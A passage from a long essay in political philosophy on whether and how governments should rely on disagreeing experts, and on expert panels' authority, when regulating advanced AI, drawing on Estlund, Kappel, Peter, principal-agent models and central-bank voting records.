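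Track records are more useful for the narrower work of a regulator. If a testing team reports that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack and criminals then use it for that, everyone can see the mistake. A minister could compare teams this way over several releases, but only their approvals would be tested. If a team persuades the government to block a model, nobody finds out whether the model would have done harm, so a team could keep a perfect record by objecting to every model.

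Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He thinks novices can sometimes justify trusting one expert over another, but that their position is often daunting. Levy is more pessimistic. He accepts that people often gain knowledge by using these kinds of evidence, but he argues that they use them mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. This tends to lead people who start with good sources to more of them, but it doesn't reliably correct people who start with bad ones. Levy would stop looking for a test that novices can apply and instead help people trust the right sources in the first place.

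### Whether expert authority depends on the public

In September 2021 the British government's vaccine advisers declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children aged 12 to 15, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) argues that Goldman's list could hardly have helped parents choose between the two positions. The experts had similar credentials and records, each side could find others who agreed with it, and in a polarised debate the hope of promotion or popularity could have biased either side.

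Giubilini and colleagues define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. They argue that on matters that affect the public, a person can't be an expert without that trust. Experts deserve it when they admit uncertainty, acknowledge that colleagues disagree, and make clear which parts of their advice rest on values. Giubilini and colleagues do not try to say whom the parents should have believed. The journal *Diametros* published replies to their paper in 2025.

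Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that authority of this kind doesn't depend on an audience. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. Watson argues that experts get their authority from the process that produces their knowledge: long training, peer review, and trust among specialists who build on each other's work. The public has no part in that process and can't judge it. Even if the doctors who blamed disease on bad air had been humbler and more open than those who blamed germs, that would be no reason to accept the bad-air theory. Ezio Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, agrees that experts don't need to be trusted to be experts, but thinks it obvious that they must be trustworthy.

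Watson also doubts that openness would win much trust. When emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for misconduct. In another case, British consumers estimated the safety of a genetically modified food fairly sensibly until they heard that the government was satisfied with it, and then their confidence fell sharply. Government certification of AI models could provoke the same reaction.

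The two sides are closer than they look on the parents' problem. Giubilini and colleagues write that rival experts might seem to cancel each other out, and Watson thinks they do. He says outsiders should then suspend judgement until the specialists settle the question, and should not let non-experts break the tie. A minister can suspend judgement about who is right but must still decide whether a model goes on sale. Watson's process is also weaker for the most advanced AI than for medicine, because frontier developers publish less than they used to and much of the evidence about their models never reaches independent reviewers.

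Other contributors to the debate disagreed about whether the vaccine dispute was over facts or values. Watson treats it as factual. Nowak reports in *Expertise, Trust and Transparency in Vaccine Policy* that Lucie White attributes it to values, because the British advisers considered only the children's health while the American advisers considered the whole population. If philosophers can't agree on this several years later, a minister reading two conflicting reports on an AI model is unlikely to work out unaided whether they differ over facts or values. Requiring each adviser to state the facts and the values separately would help.

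Watson recommends that people outside a field get to know experts in neighbouring fields, who can judge its claims better than a layperson can and have less at stake in its disputes. For example, a minister worried about AI and biological weapons could consult a trusted virologist. No field is that close to superintelligence, and Watson accepts that people without a suitable contact may have to suspend judgement.

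### Making experts answerable

A government can also try to make all experts more reliable instead of deciding which one is right. Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* argues that modern democracies can't avoid depending on experts, so they should design institutions that catch bad expert work. It proposes three groups of measures for doing this.

The first group of rules governs experts' behavior. A government can require experts to use scientific methods where these exist, publish their reasoning and background material, and submit to reviews of their performance. It can refuse to reappoint people with poor records or a stake in the matter. A testing agency for AI could adopt most of these rules at once, although it would have to keep some results secret, such as instructions for making a weapon.

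The experts' conclusions should then be reviewed by other specialists in the same field. Holst and Molander also want questions from other disciplines, civil servants, the legislature and the wider public. The experts should have to explain their main assumptions, present alternative models and say what they don't know. A legislator can ask for these things without understanding machine learning. For instance, a panel that put the risk from a model at 2 per cent would have to say how much of that figure depended on the company's security holding up.

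The third group concerns the conditions in which experts work. People reasoning alone tend to look for arguments that support what they already think, so Holst and Molander consider single-author reports risky. Groups are better at weeding out bad arguments, but only if their members think differently, since like-minded people can make their shared errors worse. For AI, this favours panels that include both LeCun's allies and Yampolskiy's. Elena Popa's *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research* (2025) shifts the focus from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. In Nowak's summary, Popa asks institutions to consider the views of all relevant scientists and seek solutions that meet the public's needs.

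These measures have drawbacks. Holst and Molander cite evidence that lay people pay less attention to the quality of an argument when an expert makes it, because they assume experts know what they are talking about. Experts often explain themselves badly, and an audience can make their discussions worse.

To see whether their proposals were realistic, Holst and Molander compared them with the European Commission's rules for its own advisers. Under these rules, experts should already state the evidence behind their advice and any "persisting uncertainty and divergent views", and officials should include both mainstream and dissenting opinion and record how they chose the experts. Holst and Molander conclude that their proposals are feasible, but they warn that practice seldom matches written rules.

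Better procedures would not make AI experts agree. Holst and Molander draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful and honest people will often reach different conclusions because evidence is complex and their different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Review can expose arithmetic errors and hidden conflicts of interest, but many of the disputes in the 2023 project would probably remain. Holst and Molander think this leaves a political question about how citizens can justify using public power when reasonable people disagree.

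## Whether appointing the experts decides the answer

Experts bring their background assumptions to a panel, so its conclusions may depend on who picked the members. In the strong form of this claim, the choice of members fixes the conclusion, and a well-informed observer could predict it before the panel met. In the weak form, the choice only makes some conclusions more likely than others.

The strong form requires an appointer who knows how each candidate would vote, can choose from either side, and can rely on the members not to change their minds, while the weak form requires only that the appointer can guess those votes better than chance.

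### A panel of seven

Suppose seven experts vote on the 10-unit rule from the earlier example, which is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. Their estimates are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and each votes for the rule if their own estimate is above 2 per cent. The median is 3 per cent, and the rule passes by four votes to three. If the government then replaces the member at 40 per cent with someone at 0.3 per cent, the median drops to 1 per cent and the rule fails by four votes to three, although the evidence hasn't changed.

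Under majority voting, a member at 2.5 per cent has the same effect as one at 40 per cent, so a government that wanted the rule would not need to appoint anyone with extreme views. The replacement changes the decision only for rules that cost between 5 and 15 units, since both panels would adopt a cheaper rule and reject a more expensive one.

Other ways of reaching a decision change which seats matter:

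| How the panel decides | With the 40% member | With the 0.3% member |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes adopt the rule | adopts | rejects |
| Five votes needed to adopt it | rejects | rejects |
| Five votes needed to reject it | adopts | adopts |
| Mean estimate above 2% | adopts (10.7%) | adopts (5.0%) |
| Geometric mean above 2% | adopts (2.8%) | rejects (1.4%) |

If adopting the rule takes five votes, this replacement doesn't change the outcome, but others would. The original panel is one vote short, so replacing the member whose estimate is 1 per cent with someone whose estimate is 5 per cent would be enough to pass the rule. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the panel needs five votes to act or five to refrain, and whoever writes its procedures makes that choice.

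Averaging the estimates also keeps this replacement from changing the result. But one member with an estimate above 14 per cent would be enough to pass the rule even if the other six put the risk at zero, so an appointer who wanted it to pass would need to choose only one member.

Under simple majority voting, replacing one member of a seven-person panel can't change the result if the panel divides five to two or more unevenly. An appointer who fills every seat has much more control, even with imperfect knowledge of the candidates. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of voting as the appointer hopes, independently of the others, the panel gives the desired result 71 per cent of the time. If each member's chance is 80 per cent, that rises to 97 per cent, which is close to the strong form of the claim.

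Drawing members by lot would stop the appointer from choosing individuals, but somebody would still have to choose the pool. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, between half and three-quarters of the machine-learning researchers who answered put the risk above 2 per cent. A panel of seven drawn at random from them would adopt the rule 50 to 93 per cent of the time. A panel of seven drawn at random from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38 per cent, would reject it more often than not.

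### Why appointers prefer allies

Political economists study appointments as a relationship between a principal, who holds authority, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. According to the ally principle, a principal does best to pick the agent whose aims are closest to their own.

A simple version of the argument places the possible decisions on a line. The best decision depends on a fact that the expert can discover and the principal can't, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen decision and the best one. A principal who decides alone loses, on average, the variance of the unknown fact, say 25. Delegating to an expert who knows the fact but wants a result 3 units too high reduces the loss to 9, and delegating to one whose bias is only 1 unit reduces it to 1. The less biased expert is the better choice if both know equally much, but a principal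 might reasonably prefer a biased expert to an ally who knows little.

Squaring the distance assumes that the principal dislikes risk, but Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on that assumption. The ally principle has exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe a case in which it fails for small changes in the bias of a moderately biased agent. Politicians also usually delegate to an institution rather than to one person. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* models an institution whose members want different things, and finds that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the principle. A minister who appoints an ally to run a testing agency still depends on the staff who design the tests.

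#### Experts who share the aim but not the belief

Most AI experts want to avoid catastrophe, so the more relevant case is an expert who shares the principal's aims but starts from different beliefs. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, analyse this case. The principal and the adviser both want the decision to match the true state of the world. Before seeing any evidence, the principal's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is µ, and they are equally unsure. If they both then see the same piece of evidence, s, their best guesses become:

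- principal: w × s
- adviser: w × s + (1 − w) × µ

Here w is the weight that the evidence deserves, from 0 if it is worthless to 1 if it is conclusive, and µ is the original difference between the principal's and the expert's beliefs. After both see the evidence, the remaining difference is (1 − w) × µ. If w is 0.9, the evidence removes nine-tenths of the original difference, but if w is 0.1, nine-tenths remains. A principal who hands over the decision therefore has reason to choose someone with similar beliefs, especially when the evidence is weak. For tests of whether a model can break into a computer system, w is probably closer to 0.9, and for forecasts of losing control of superintelligence, it is closer to 0.1.

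If experts always worked equally hard, a principal would want a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik show that when advisers choose how much effort to put into finding evidence, the principal may do better with one who disagrees. An adviser who thinks the principal is wrong expects evidence to change the principal's mind, and so has more reason to look for it. The principal also knows that advisers tend to hide evidence against their own opinions, and suspects a dissenting adviser who brings nothing of doing so. The adviser works harder to avoid that suspicion. Che and Kartik's example is Galileo, who was trying to persuade people who found the idea of a moving Earth absurd.

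An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker will sometimes withhold inconvenient evidence. When the disagreement is small, this drawback is negligible, but the adviser's extra effort to gather evidence is not. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees at least a little.

The benefit depends on the principal keeping the final decision, because an expert who holds the power to decide has nobody to persuade and so loses much of the reason for the extra effort. A government that wants a well-researched report therefore has some reason to appoint people who disagree with it, but one that is giving away a decision has a stronger reason to appoint allies. The selection claim is therefore more worrying for a licensing commission than for a body that only reports.

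Che and Kartik assume that advisers can hide evidence but not falsify it, and that the person they advise can judge objectively what it means. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. A minister who can't tell whether an experiment on today's models applies to superintelligence benefits less from a dissenting adviser's effort than the theory predicts.

### Hawks and doves

Central banks offer the best evidence on how appointments affect expert decisions, because many publish how each member voted. A hawk is a member who leans towards higher interest rates to hold down inflation, and a dove is one who leans towards lower rates.

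In *From Doves to Hawks*, Hix, Høyland and Vivyan (2009) used votes on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee between 1997 and 2008 to place its members on a scale from dovish to hawkish. They compared departing members with their successors and tracked the position of the median member, who decides close votes. They concluded that the British government was able to move the median through its appointments. This is good evidence for the weak form of the selection claim, from a committee that Parliament made independent to keep politicians away from interest rates.

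Governments cannot easily determine what a committee will decide just by hiring from a particular profession. The economist Sylvester Eijffinger and his colleagues estimated central bankers' preferences from their votes. Members from the bank's own staff tended to be centrists, and most of the members with strong views came from outside. Former academics and people from industry differed more among themselves than career central bankers did. But the median member's position didn't vary systematically with career background, so a government that wanted a hawk would have to look at each candidate's views.

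Members' voting can also change once they are in office. Hansen and McMahon, in *Delayed Doves*, found that outside members of the Bank of England's committee at first voted like the insiders, but after about a year began voting for substantially lower rates. Their theoretical model implied that members who start out voting alike should not drift apart in this way. These members' early votes were a poor guide to their later ones, which counts against the strong form unless the government foresaw the change.

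The United States Federal Reserve is a recent example of how little an appointment can guarantee. By July 2026, Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice as chair, had faced more early dissents than any chair since 1970, as Burns (2026) reports in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*. The committee raised rates in September and held them in October, when two of its 12 voters wanted a further rise. One was Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board whom Trump has tried to remove, and her vote went against his wishes, according to The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture*. The other was Beth Hammack, who heads the regional Reserve Bank in Cleveland. A board member and the head of a regional bank rarely dissent together, as Gioino (2026) notes in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*.

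The October dispute was over a quarter of a percentage point, on a rate between 3.75 and 4 per cent. Central bankers mostly learn the same economic models and study the same data, so even a hawk and a dove usually propose similar rates. They are also accountable for meeting a numerical target. The Fed has missed its 2 per cent inflation target for six years, and Warsh has acknowledged that this frustrates Americans. Having a target didn't prevent the failure, but it lets everyone see it.

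Neither limit applies well to AI catastrophe, because the camps start from different assumptions and have no target to check them against. Appointments can move an interest rate by a fraction of a point, but on an AI panel they could determine whether a model is approved or banned.

### Friedman's case against technocracy

Jeffrey Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) argues more generally that policymakers lack the knowledge they claim. Its argument relies more on the ideas of the people whom experts try to govern than on disagreement among experts, though readers sometimes take the book to be about that disagreement.

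Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, lists four things that Friedman thinks policymakers need to know: which problems are real and significant, what causes them, which actions would reduce them, and what those actions would cost, including unintended costs. Disagreement among experts shows only that the answers aren't obvious. In *Technocratic Naiveté*, one of the book's chapters, Friedman argues that honest people can disagree about the answers because most of this knowledge lies outside anyone's direct experience. This responds to the possible objection that the answers are obvious and that the people who dispute them are serving special interests.

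Friedman's main argument starts from the fact that most policies work by changing what people do. As Gunn (2020) explains in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, policymakers must predict how people will respond to a rule, which depends on how they interpret it. People interpret rules using ideas they have picked up over their lives, and these differ from person to person. Friedman denies that statisticians can treat the differences as random noise that averages out, because each person's ideas have specific causes. A regulator that misjudges those ideas will cause unintended consequences.

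If the argument is right, it would be hard to predict whether an AI licensing rule would lead companies to train more carefully, move abroad or rush out a model before the rule took effect. The argument applies much less to whether a model can write working malware, because testers can find that out without predicting anyone's behaviour.

Friedman also argues that learning more can make experts more dogmatic. People notice information that fits their existing interpretation and dismiss the rest as irrelevant or absurd, so an expert who has learned a lot may simply have collected more reasons to be confident. He calls this a "spiral of conviction", citing influential economists who knew of facts that contradicted their account of the 2008 financial crisis but explained them away. If he is right, an appointer can expect experts to keep the views they arrived with. The eight-week project in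 2023 fits this pattern, although its participants may also have had good reasons for keeping their views.

Friedman does not trust ordinary voters either. He thinks they tend to see social problems as simple and to judge politicians only by their intentions. Where possible, he would rather let people leave situations that make them unhappy, for example by changing jobs, and redistribute wealth so that they can afford to. This remedy cannot work against human extinction, because it relies on people surviving a bad arrangement and comparing it with another.

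Gunn discusses several critics of Friedman's argument. Zeynep Pamuk asks for evidence that differences in people's ideas cause errors large enough to matter. Oscar Larsson thinks shared social structures make people fairly predictable, and Robert Reamer thinks a shared language does. Moore objects that Friedman calls almost anyone who tries to solve social problems a technocrat, including voters with no power or special knowledge, so his critique covers nearly all of modern democratic politics. Moore adds that experts would have to design the institutions that let people leave. Friedman accepts that his remedy would need some of the same uncertain predictions, but argues that it would need fewer. He also says theorists can't know whether existing technocracies do more harm than good overall, so his conclusion is more modest than his book's title suggests.

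Julian Reiss comes closer to the selection claim. In Gunn's account, he makes disagreement among experts the main objection to technocracy, because the public is by definition unqualified to settle it. In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts* (2019), Reiss argues that there is no uncontroversial knowledge in social science, and concludes that society should keep experts in check rather than give them more power. Eric MacGilvray, another of the critics, suggests that responsible political leaders could do the checking, since they can sort through the claims of rival experts. Friedman replies in *Political Epistemology, Technocracy, and Political Anthropology* (2020) that a leader can mean to act responsibly without knowing what a policy will do.

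### Whether rules can restrain the appointer

Defenders of delegation can accept that appointments matter but argue that good institutional rules keep the effect small. For example, a legislature can narrow the question the panel has to answer. If the law told the panel of seven to block any model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, the members' estimates of extinction risk would no longer matter. A mandate to prevent "unacceptable risk" would leave them as divided as before, and so would a threshold of 2 per cent, because they would still disagree about whether the risk exceeded it. A more precise mandate leaves less for the panel to decide because the legislature has already made more of the decision.

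Professional norms also restrain experts. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, describes experts as having divided loyalties because they answer both to their employers and to other specialists. Even experts who work for campaign groups usually want to stay credible with their peers, which probably explains some of the central bankers' moderation. But an expert on AI risk can keep the respect of one camp while the other finds the same views absurd, so peer pressure may hold members to their camp's position instead of drawing them towards the centre.

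New evidence could overcome the effect of appointments if it were strong enough. Suppose researchers made a discovery 21 times more likely if catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't. By the rules of probability, the most sceptical of the seven would raise their estimate from 0.1 to about 2.1 per cent, and every member would support the rule. But all seven would have to agree on the figure of 21, and participants in the 2023 project interpreted the same hypothetical finding in opposite ways.

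Staggered terms prevent a single government from choosing the whole panel at once. If one of the seven seats came up every two years, a government with a four-year term would fill two. Replacing one member can reverse a four-to-three majority, but replacing two can't reverse a six-to-one majority. So staggering protects a panel best when its members mostly agree and the choice of members matters least.

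Spreading appointments among several people gives a divided panel more protection. The president doesn't choose the heads of the Fed's regional banks, including Hammack, and they hold five of the committee's 12 votes. Neither arrangement works if a government can dismiss the members it dislikes, so members need legal protection from removal during their fixed terms.

Courts can strike down a decision that ignores the law or the evidence, but judges reviewing a regulator seldom try to settle the science themselves. They usually check whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. Either version of the seven-member panel could competently defend its result in a written opinion, one citing the worried experts and the other the sceptics, and a court might well uphold either.

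Together, these rules make the strong form of the selection claim unlikely to hold for a body with a narrow, testable mandate. They help much less when a body must judge the risk of losing control of superintelligence. In that case the weak form is nearly unavoidable, and the strong form may be close to true.

Leaving the decision to elected politicians would not solve the problem, because ministers choose experts too. A minister who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can pick advisers who agree, and may not have to publish their names. Moore points out that people often respond to a claim of expertise by asking whose experts these are, and that question applies equally to a minister's private advisers and a statutory commission. But voters can remove a minister, unlike a commission, if they know enough about the choice to object.

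Moore describes one arrangement in which voters tell politicians which problems trouble them, and politicians authorise experts, question them and demand reasons. The voters don't have to judge the science. But whoever appoints the experts can weaken this supervision out of public view. Moore cites a criminal justice expert who resigned from the British government's drugs advisory council, complaining that new appointments were being politically vetted.

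A legislature could make the selection of an AI panel more transparent by requiring the government to publish its reasons for choosing each nominee, and by asking nominees to publish their estimates of the risk and what would change them. Publishing these estimates would also make it easier for a government to fill the panel with people who agree with it, although a government that wanted to do so could usually find out candidates' views anyway.

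## Whether expertise gives a right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing best does not give experts the right to decide for others. Even if a legislature chose its AI panel as well as anyone could, and the members understood the risk better than everybody else in the country, their expertise would not, in his view, explain why a company had to obey them when they blocked its model. Philosophers have argued for nearly twenty years about whether he is right.

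### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund's target is an old argument for rule by the knowledgeable:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. So those people should rule.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. Anyone who calls a politician incompetent assumes as much. But he denies that anything follows about who should rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

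He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by giving them commands. A state can imprison people without having this authority, and a person can be right about everything and still lack it.

Estlund compares politics with medicine. Holding a vote on a diagnosis would be absurd, and a patient with good reason to trust a doctor should listen to her. But her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and few people have ever consented to their government. John Locke argued that people consent by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that they could then consent without noticing, although the point of requiring consent is to let them decide. An AI company that hires outside testers and agrees by contract to accept their verdict has consented, as the patient has. A commission imposed on a company by statute lacks that consent, so it needs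 some other basis for its orders.

Someone could try to repair the argument by adding a premise that whoever knows best may rule. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund applied this premise to religion. If it were true, whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was correct, and sufficiently powerful Catholics could settle that question for themselves. He thinks the argument is no better when applied to economists, and the same objection applies to alignment researchers.

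### Whose doubts count

Estlund explains the Catholic case by what people believe. Even if the pope has a direct line to God, atheists doubt it, and their doubt would count despite being mistaken. But if every doubt counted, a Nazi could veto any principle of equality. Estlund therefore proposes that a justification of authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, including the belief that one race has a right to rule others, but not views that are merely false.

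Under this condition, which philosophers call qualified acceptability, an expert body can't base its right to rule on the premise that its members know best if someone with a qualified view could reject that premise, even if it is true. Estlund conjectures that the condition would exclude any claim that one group has better political knowledge than everyone else.

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters in politics. If democracy were valuable only because it treats people equally, tossing a coin between two bills would do just as well as voting on them. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer has to keep a convicted prisoner locked up even if he thinks the jury got it wrong, but only because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. Democratic laws bind people in the same way, within limits, because voting after public debate does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure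 that all qualified views can accept. Estlund's theory therefore leaves room for strict AI laws, and a sceptic who loses a vote on banning superintelligence has to obey the ban.

### A panel that the other camp rejects

Suppose a commission can refuse licences on its own judgement. Most of its members come from the worried camp, and they block a model because they see a 5 per cent chance that it will lead to a loss of human control. Can a reasonable citizen who trusts Narayanan and Kapoor reject the commission's claim to know better?

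By Estlund's standard the citizen has a strong case, because the doubt doesn't have to be correct and it has respectable support, including the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk. Estlund has accepted far more speculative doubts. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, answers that education might bring biases nobody has identified yet, much as American college graduates were once mostly white, male and Christian. He calls this worry "conjectural" but says none of his critics has shown it to be unreasonable. Doubts about an AI commission can be much more specific, because people can look up the members' funders and past estimates, and may suspect that the government chose them for their conclusions. A citizen who trusts Yudkowsky could reject a commission of sceptics on the same grounds.

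A defender of the commission could reply that many doubters know little about the subject, as Field's survey suggests. But this reply would disqualify at most the uninformed doubters, not the sceptics who studied the arguments at length in the 2023 project.

The commission can give a better reply by claiming less. If it blocks a model because tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it relies on methods that both camps accept. A citizen who trusts a different camp on superintelligence would still have to find a flaw in the tests to have grounds for objecting.

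Giving experts an advisory role is easier to justify than letting them decide, because an advisory body gives no orders. On Estlund's account, people may form their own opinions from whatever sources they think best, and his condition applies only when someone justifies authority or coercion. A minister can therefore listen to either camp. The distinction between advising and deciding is weaker if the law obliges the minister to follow the advice or if the minister can't check it, although voters can still blame the minister for the result.

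### Whether knowledge can ever justify authority

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, points out that people who warn of the expert/boss fallacy all deny that expertise is sufficient for authority, but may disagree about whether it is necessary. Some think authority requires expertise along with something else. Others think authority doesn't require expertise, because it has a different source.

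On Peter's interpretation, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks legitimate authority requires expertise. Raz argues that an authority exists to serve the people under it. Its orders are justified if people who follow them act more in line with the reasons they already have than they would by following their own judgement. Peter argues that this takes knowledge, or at least a willingness to defer to people who have it. A flight attendant who panics during an emergency and shouts random instructions has no legitimate authority, even if the instructions happen to get everyone out.

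Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, answers Raz with the example of a financial adviser. She knows how you should save for retirement, and you would do better if you treated her advice as an order. She still can't give you orders, because you don't have to answer to her. For Darwall, authority comes from relationships in which people can hold one another to account, and an elected government has it because elections create such a relationship. Raz conceded that expert opinion alone creates no duty to obey, but maintained that expertise matters when combined with other considerations, such as the need for people to coordinate.

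Peter thinks that expertise can justify authority, but only when an order, unlike advice, activates a reason that people already have. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing activates the reason drivers already had to stop if someone began to cross. The financial adviser's recommendation activates no such reason, but a rule about which side of the road to use does, because every driver already has a reason to do what the others do.

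The driving example does little to support an expert's right to decide, since choosing between left and right takes no knowledge. The flight attendant example is better, because passengers have to act together and a competent attendant knows which exits are safe. An AI regulator might be in a similar position if each company would test its models for longer provided its rivals did too. A common rule would activate a reason the companies already had, and writing a useful rule would take expertise. A company that thought the tests were pointless would have no such reason.

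Peter expects these conditions to fail often, because in politics "expertise tends to run out rather quickly". Questions such as abortion and climate policy mix facts and values that are both hard to establish. Where people validly contest the experts' claims, those claims can't justify authority. It would be absurd if every government decision on these questions were illegitimate, so expertise can't be necessary for legitimacy either. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and accept the ruling without believing it shows who was right. Peter thinks political institutions can gain authority in a similar way.

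The risk of losing control of AI is plausibly a case of valid contest, since the people who contest it include leading computer scientists who know their opponents' arguments. Peter doesn't say exactly how to tell valid contest from mere denial. On her view, governments are also wrong to disregard the expertise available to them, for example by approving a model after ignoring clear test results. In the preface to her later book, *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, she adds that failing to protect people from potentially catastrophic outcomes is itself a source of illegitimacy, and that democratic decision-making might not offer enough protection. People worried about AI risk could use this to defend a powerful AI commission, but sceptics would deny that the commission's measures were necessary.

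### Disputes about facts

Most theories of legitimacy were designed for clashes of values, such as religious ones. In *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, Kappel (2017) asks what happens when people disagree about facts. He imagines two groups, Affirmers and Deniers, who have the same values and would want the same policy if they agreed on one factual claim, P. They have shared their evidence and argued for years, and neither side will change its mind. Kappel assumes that neither needs to be irrational, because their background beliefs lead them to trust different authorities and interpret the evidence differently.

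One of Kappel's real examples is genetically modified food. In 2010, 66 per cent of people in the European Union worried about it, although he says no regulator or scientific study had documented the risks they feared. European politicians restricted it anyway. For AI, P might be the claim that systems built with today's methods will escape human control.

Kappel thinks the losing side should be able to accept a legitimate decision while still believing it is wrong. So legitimacy has to be different from correctness, at least one option has to qualify as legitimate, and both sides must be able to agree which one it is. Legitimacy should also have some connection with correctness, or nobody would have much reason to respect it. He tries several definitions of legitimacy, and each fails.

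| A policy is legitimate if both groups would choose it | Why this fails |
|---|---|
| if they knew the truth about P | They disagree about P, so they can't agree which policy this is |
| if they were fully rational | Each group thinks its own belief is the rational one, and if both are, no policy qualifies |
| if their beliefs were reasonable | Both groups may already be reasonable and want different policies |
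| as the highest-ranked option they can agree on | With only two options there may be nothing in between |
| using only the beliefs they share | The choice ignores the question that divides them, so it has little connection with the truth about P |

The lack of a middle option is a problem when an agency has to approve or block a model, but regulators can sometimes create such an option, as the US government did when it had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 to a limited group first.

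Kappel's objection to relying on shared beliefs applies to the joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team. They agreed on measures by setting aside the question of whether advanced AI will escape human control, and if it will, those measures may be far too weak. The objection is less damaging here than in Kappel's example, because testing and disclosure can produce evidence on that question.

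He published an earlier version of the paper in *Expertise and Democracy*, a collection edited by Holst (2014). Its introduction lists the solutions he considered: legitimacy may not apply to factual disputes at all, one of the requirements may have to go, or different decisions may need different tests. Governments could also choose on other grounds, such as expected benefit or fairness. Expected benefit would not settle the AI dispute, because the camps put different probabilities into the calculation.

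Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that citizens can't always tell whether their government is acting legitimately. He gives the example of a conscript who finds no evidence that a war is just, because only top politicians and diplomats know the reasons that make it just. A company could be in a similar position if an AI agency blocked its model because of secret test results. Even if Brinkmann is right, the company couldn't tell whether the agency was abusing its power.

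### Objections to Estlund's condition

Caplan answered Estlund in the same exchange on Cato Unbound. He found "because I know best" a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's condition was nearly circular. If popularity decides which views are reasonable, the condition assumes that the majority should win. Otherwise, many ordinary views may be unreasonable, and Caplan called the average American's opinions on economics "at least moderately crazy and vicious". He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be the boss.

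Estlund avoids the circle because he doesn't use popularity as his standard. He notes that people who were reasonable in the everyday sense disagreed about racial and sexual equality not long ago, and he gives no weight to objections that deny such equality. But he admits that he has no general account of which objections count, so he can't answer Caplan's question precisely. The question matters less for AI catastrophe than for economics, because Caplan was setting experts against the public, whereas a citizen who rejects one group of AI experts can usually side with another.

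A harder problem is that the condition must itself be acceptable to everyone with a qualified view, because Estlund uses it to justify political arrangements. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, gives the example of a rule that authority must be acceptable to all redheads. Many redheads would reject that rule, so by its own terms nobody could use it. A workable standard has to pick out a set of people who all recognise one another, and nobody else, as qualified. Lister doubts that this is likely, because people differ by degrees and tend to find those with similar views reasonable.

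Suppose the qualified estimates of AI risk ran from 0.1 to 50 per cent. Someone whose own estimate was 50 per cent would then have to regard 0.1 per cent as reasonable and 55 per cent as unreasonable.

Estlund replies that a view qualifies only if it accepts the correct standard, so anyone who rejects the standard has no veto. Lister objects that the standard then passes the test by definition, which in effect exempts it. In defence, Estlund imagines Mary, who holds decent views but thinks that nobody who is mistaken about anything is owed a justification. It seems right to disqualify Mary because of her opinion about who is owed a justification. This shows that Estlund's reply isn't merely ad hoc, though it doesn't show that his standard is the correct one. He agrees that the case is inconclusive, and calls such a premise a "provisional leap", adopted to see what theory results. A government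 could reasonably want firmer grounds before giving up the idea of an AI commission.

Lister also asks what should happen when qualified people disagree. Estlund's default is that nobody has authority. If that default applied directly to a release decision, the company could go ahead, as the sceptics want. Worried citizens would have no matching veto, since a company that releases a model isn't exercising state power. Kappel assumes there is no such asymmetry, because the realistic alternative to one set of coercive rules is usually another set. Lister makes a related point about laws against domestic violence, which restrain the attacker but also stop the state from treating a person who defends the victim as an assailant. A state with no AI rules would still use its police against anyone who tried to prevent a release by force, so it is hard to say whether having AI rules or having none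 involves less state power.

Thomas Nagel's weaker version of the condition allows a government to act on disputed reasons if both sides can argue about them by a common method and the dispute doesn't end in a mere clash of outlooks. Lister considers this the most plausible way to avoid the self-application problem, but Estlund's stricter wording excludes it. Under Nagel's version, a commission could probably act on disputed test results. It would have a weaker case for acting on disputed claims about superintelligence, because the camps share scientific methods but disagree about whether long theoretical arguments count as evidence.

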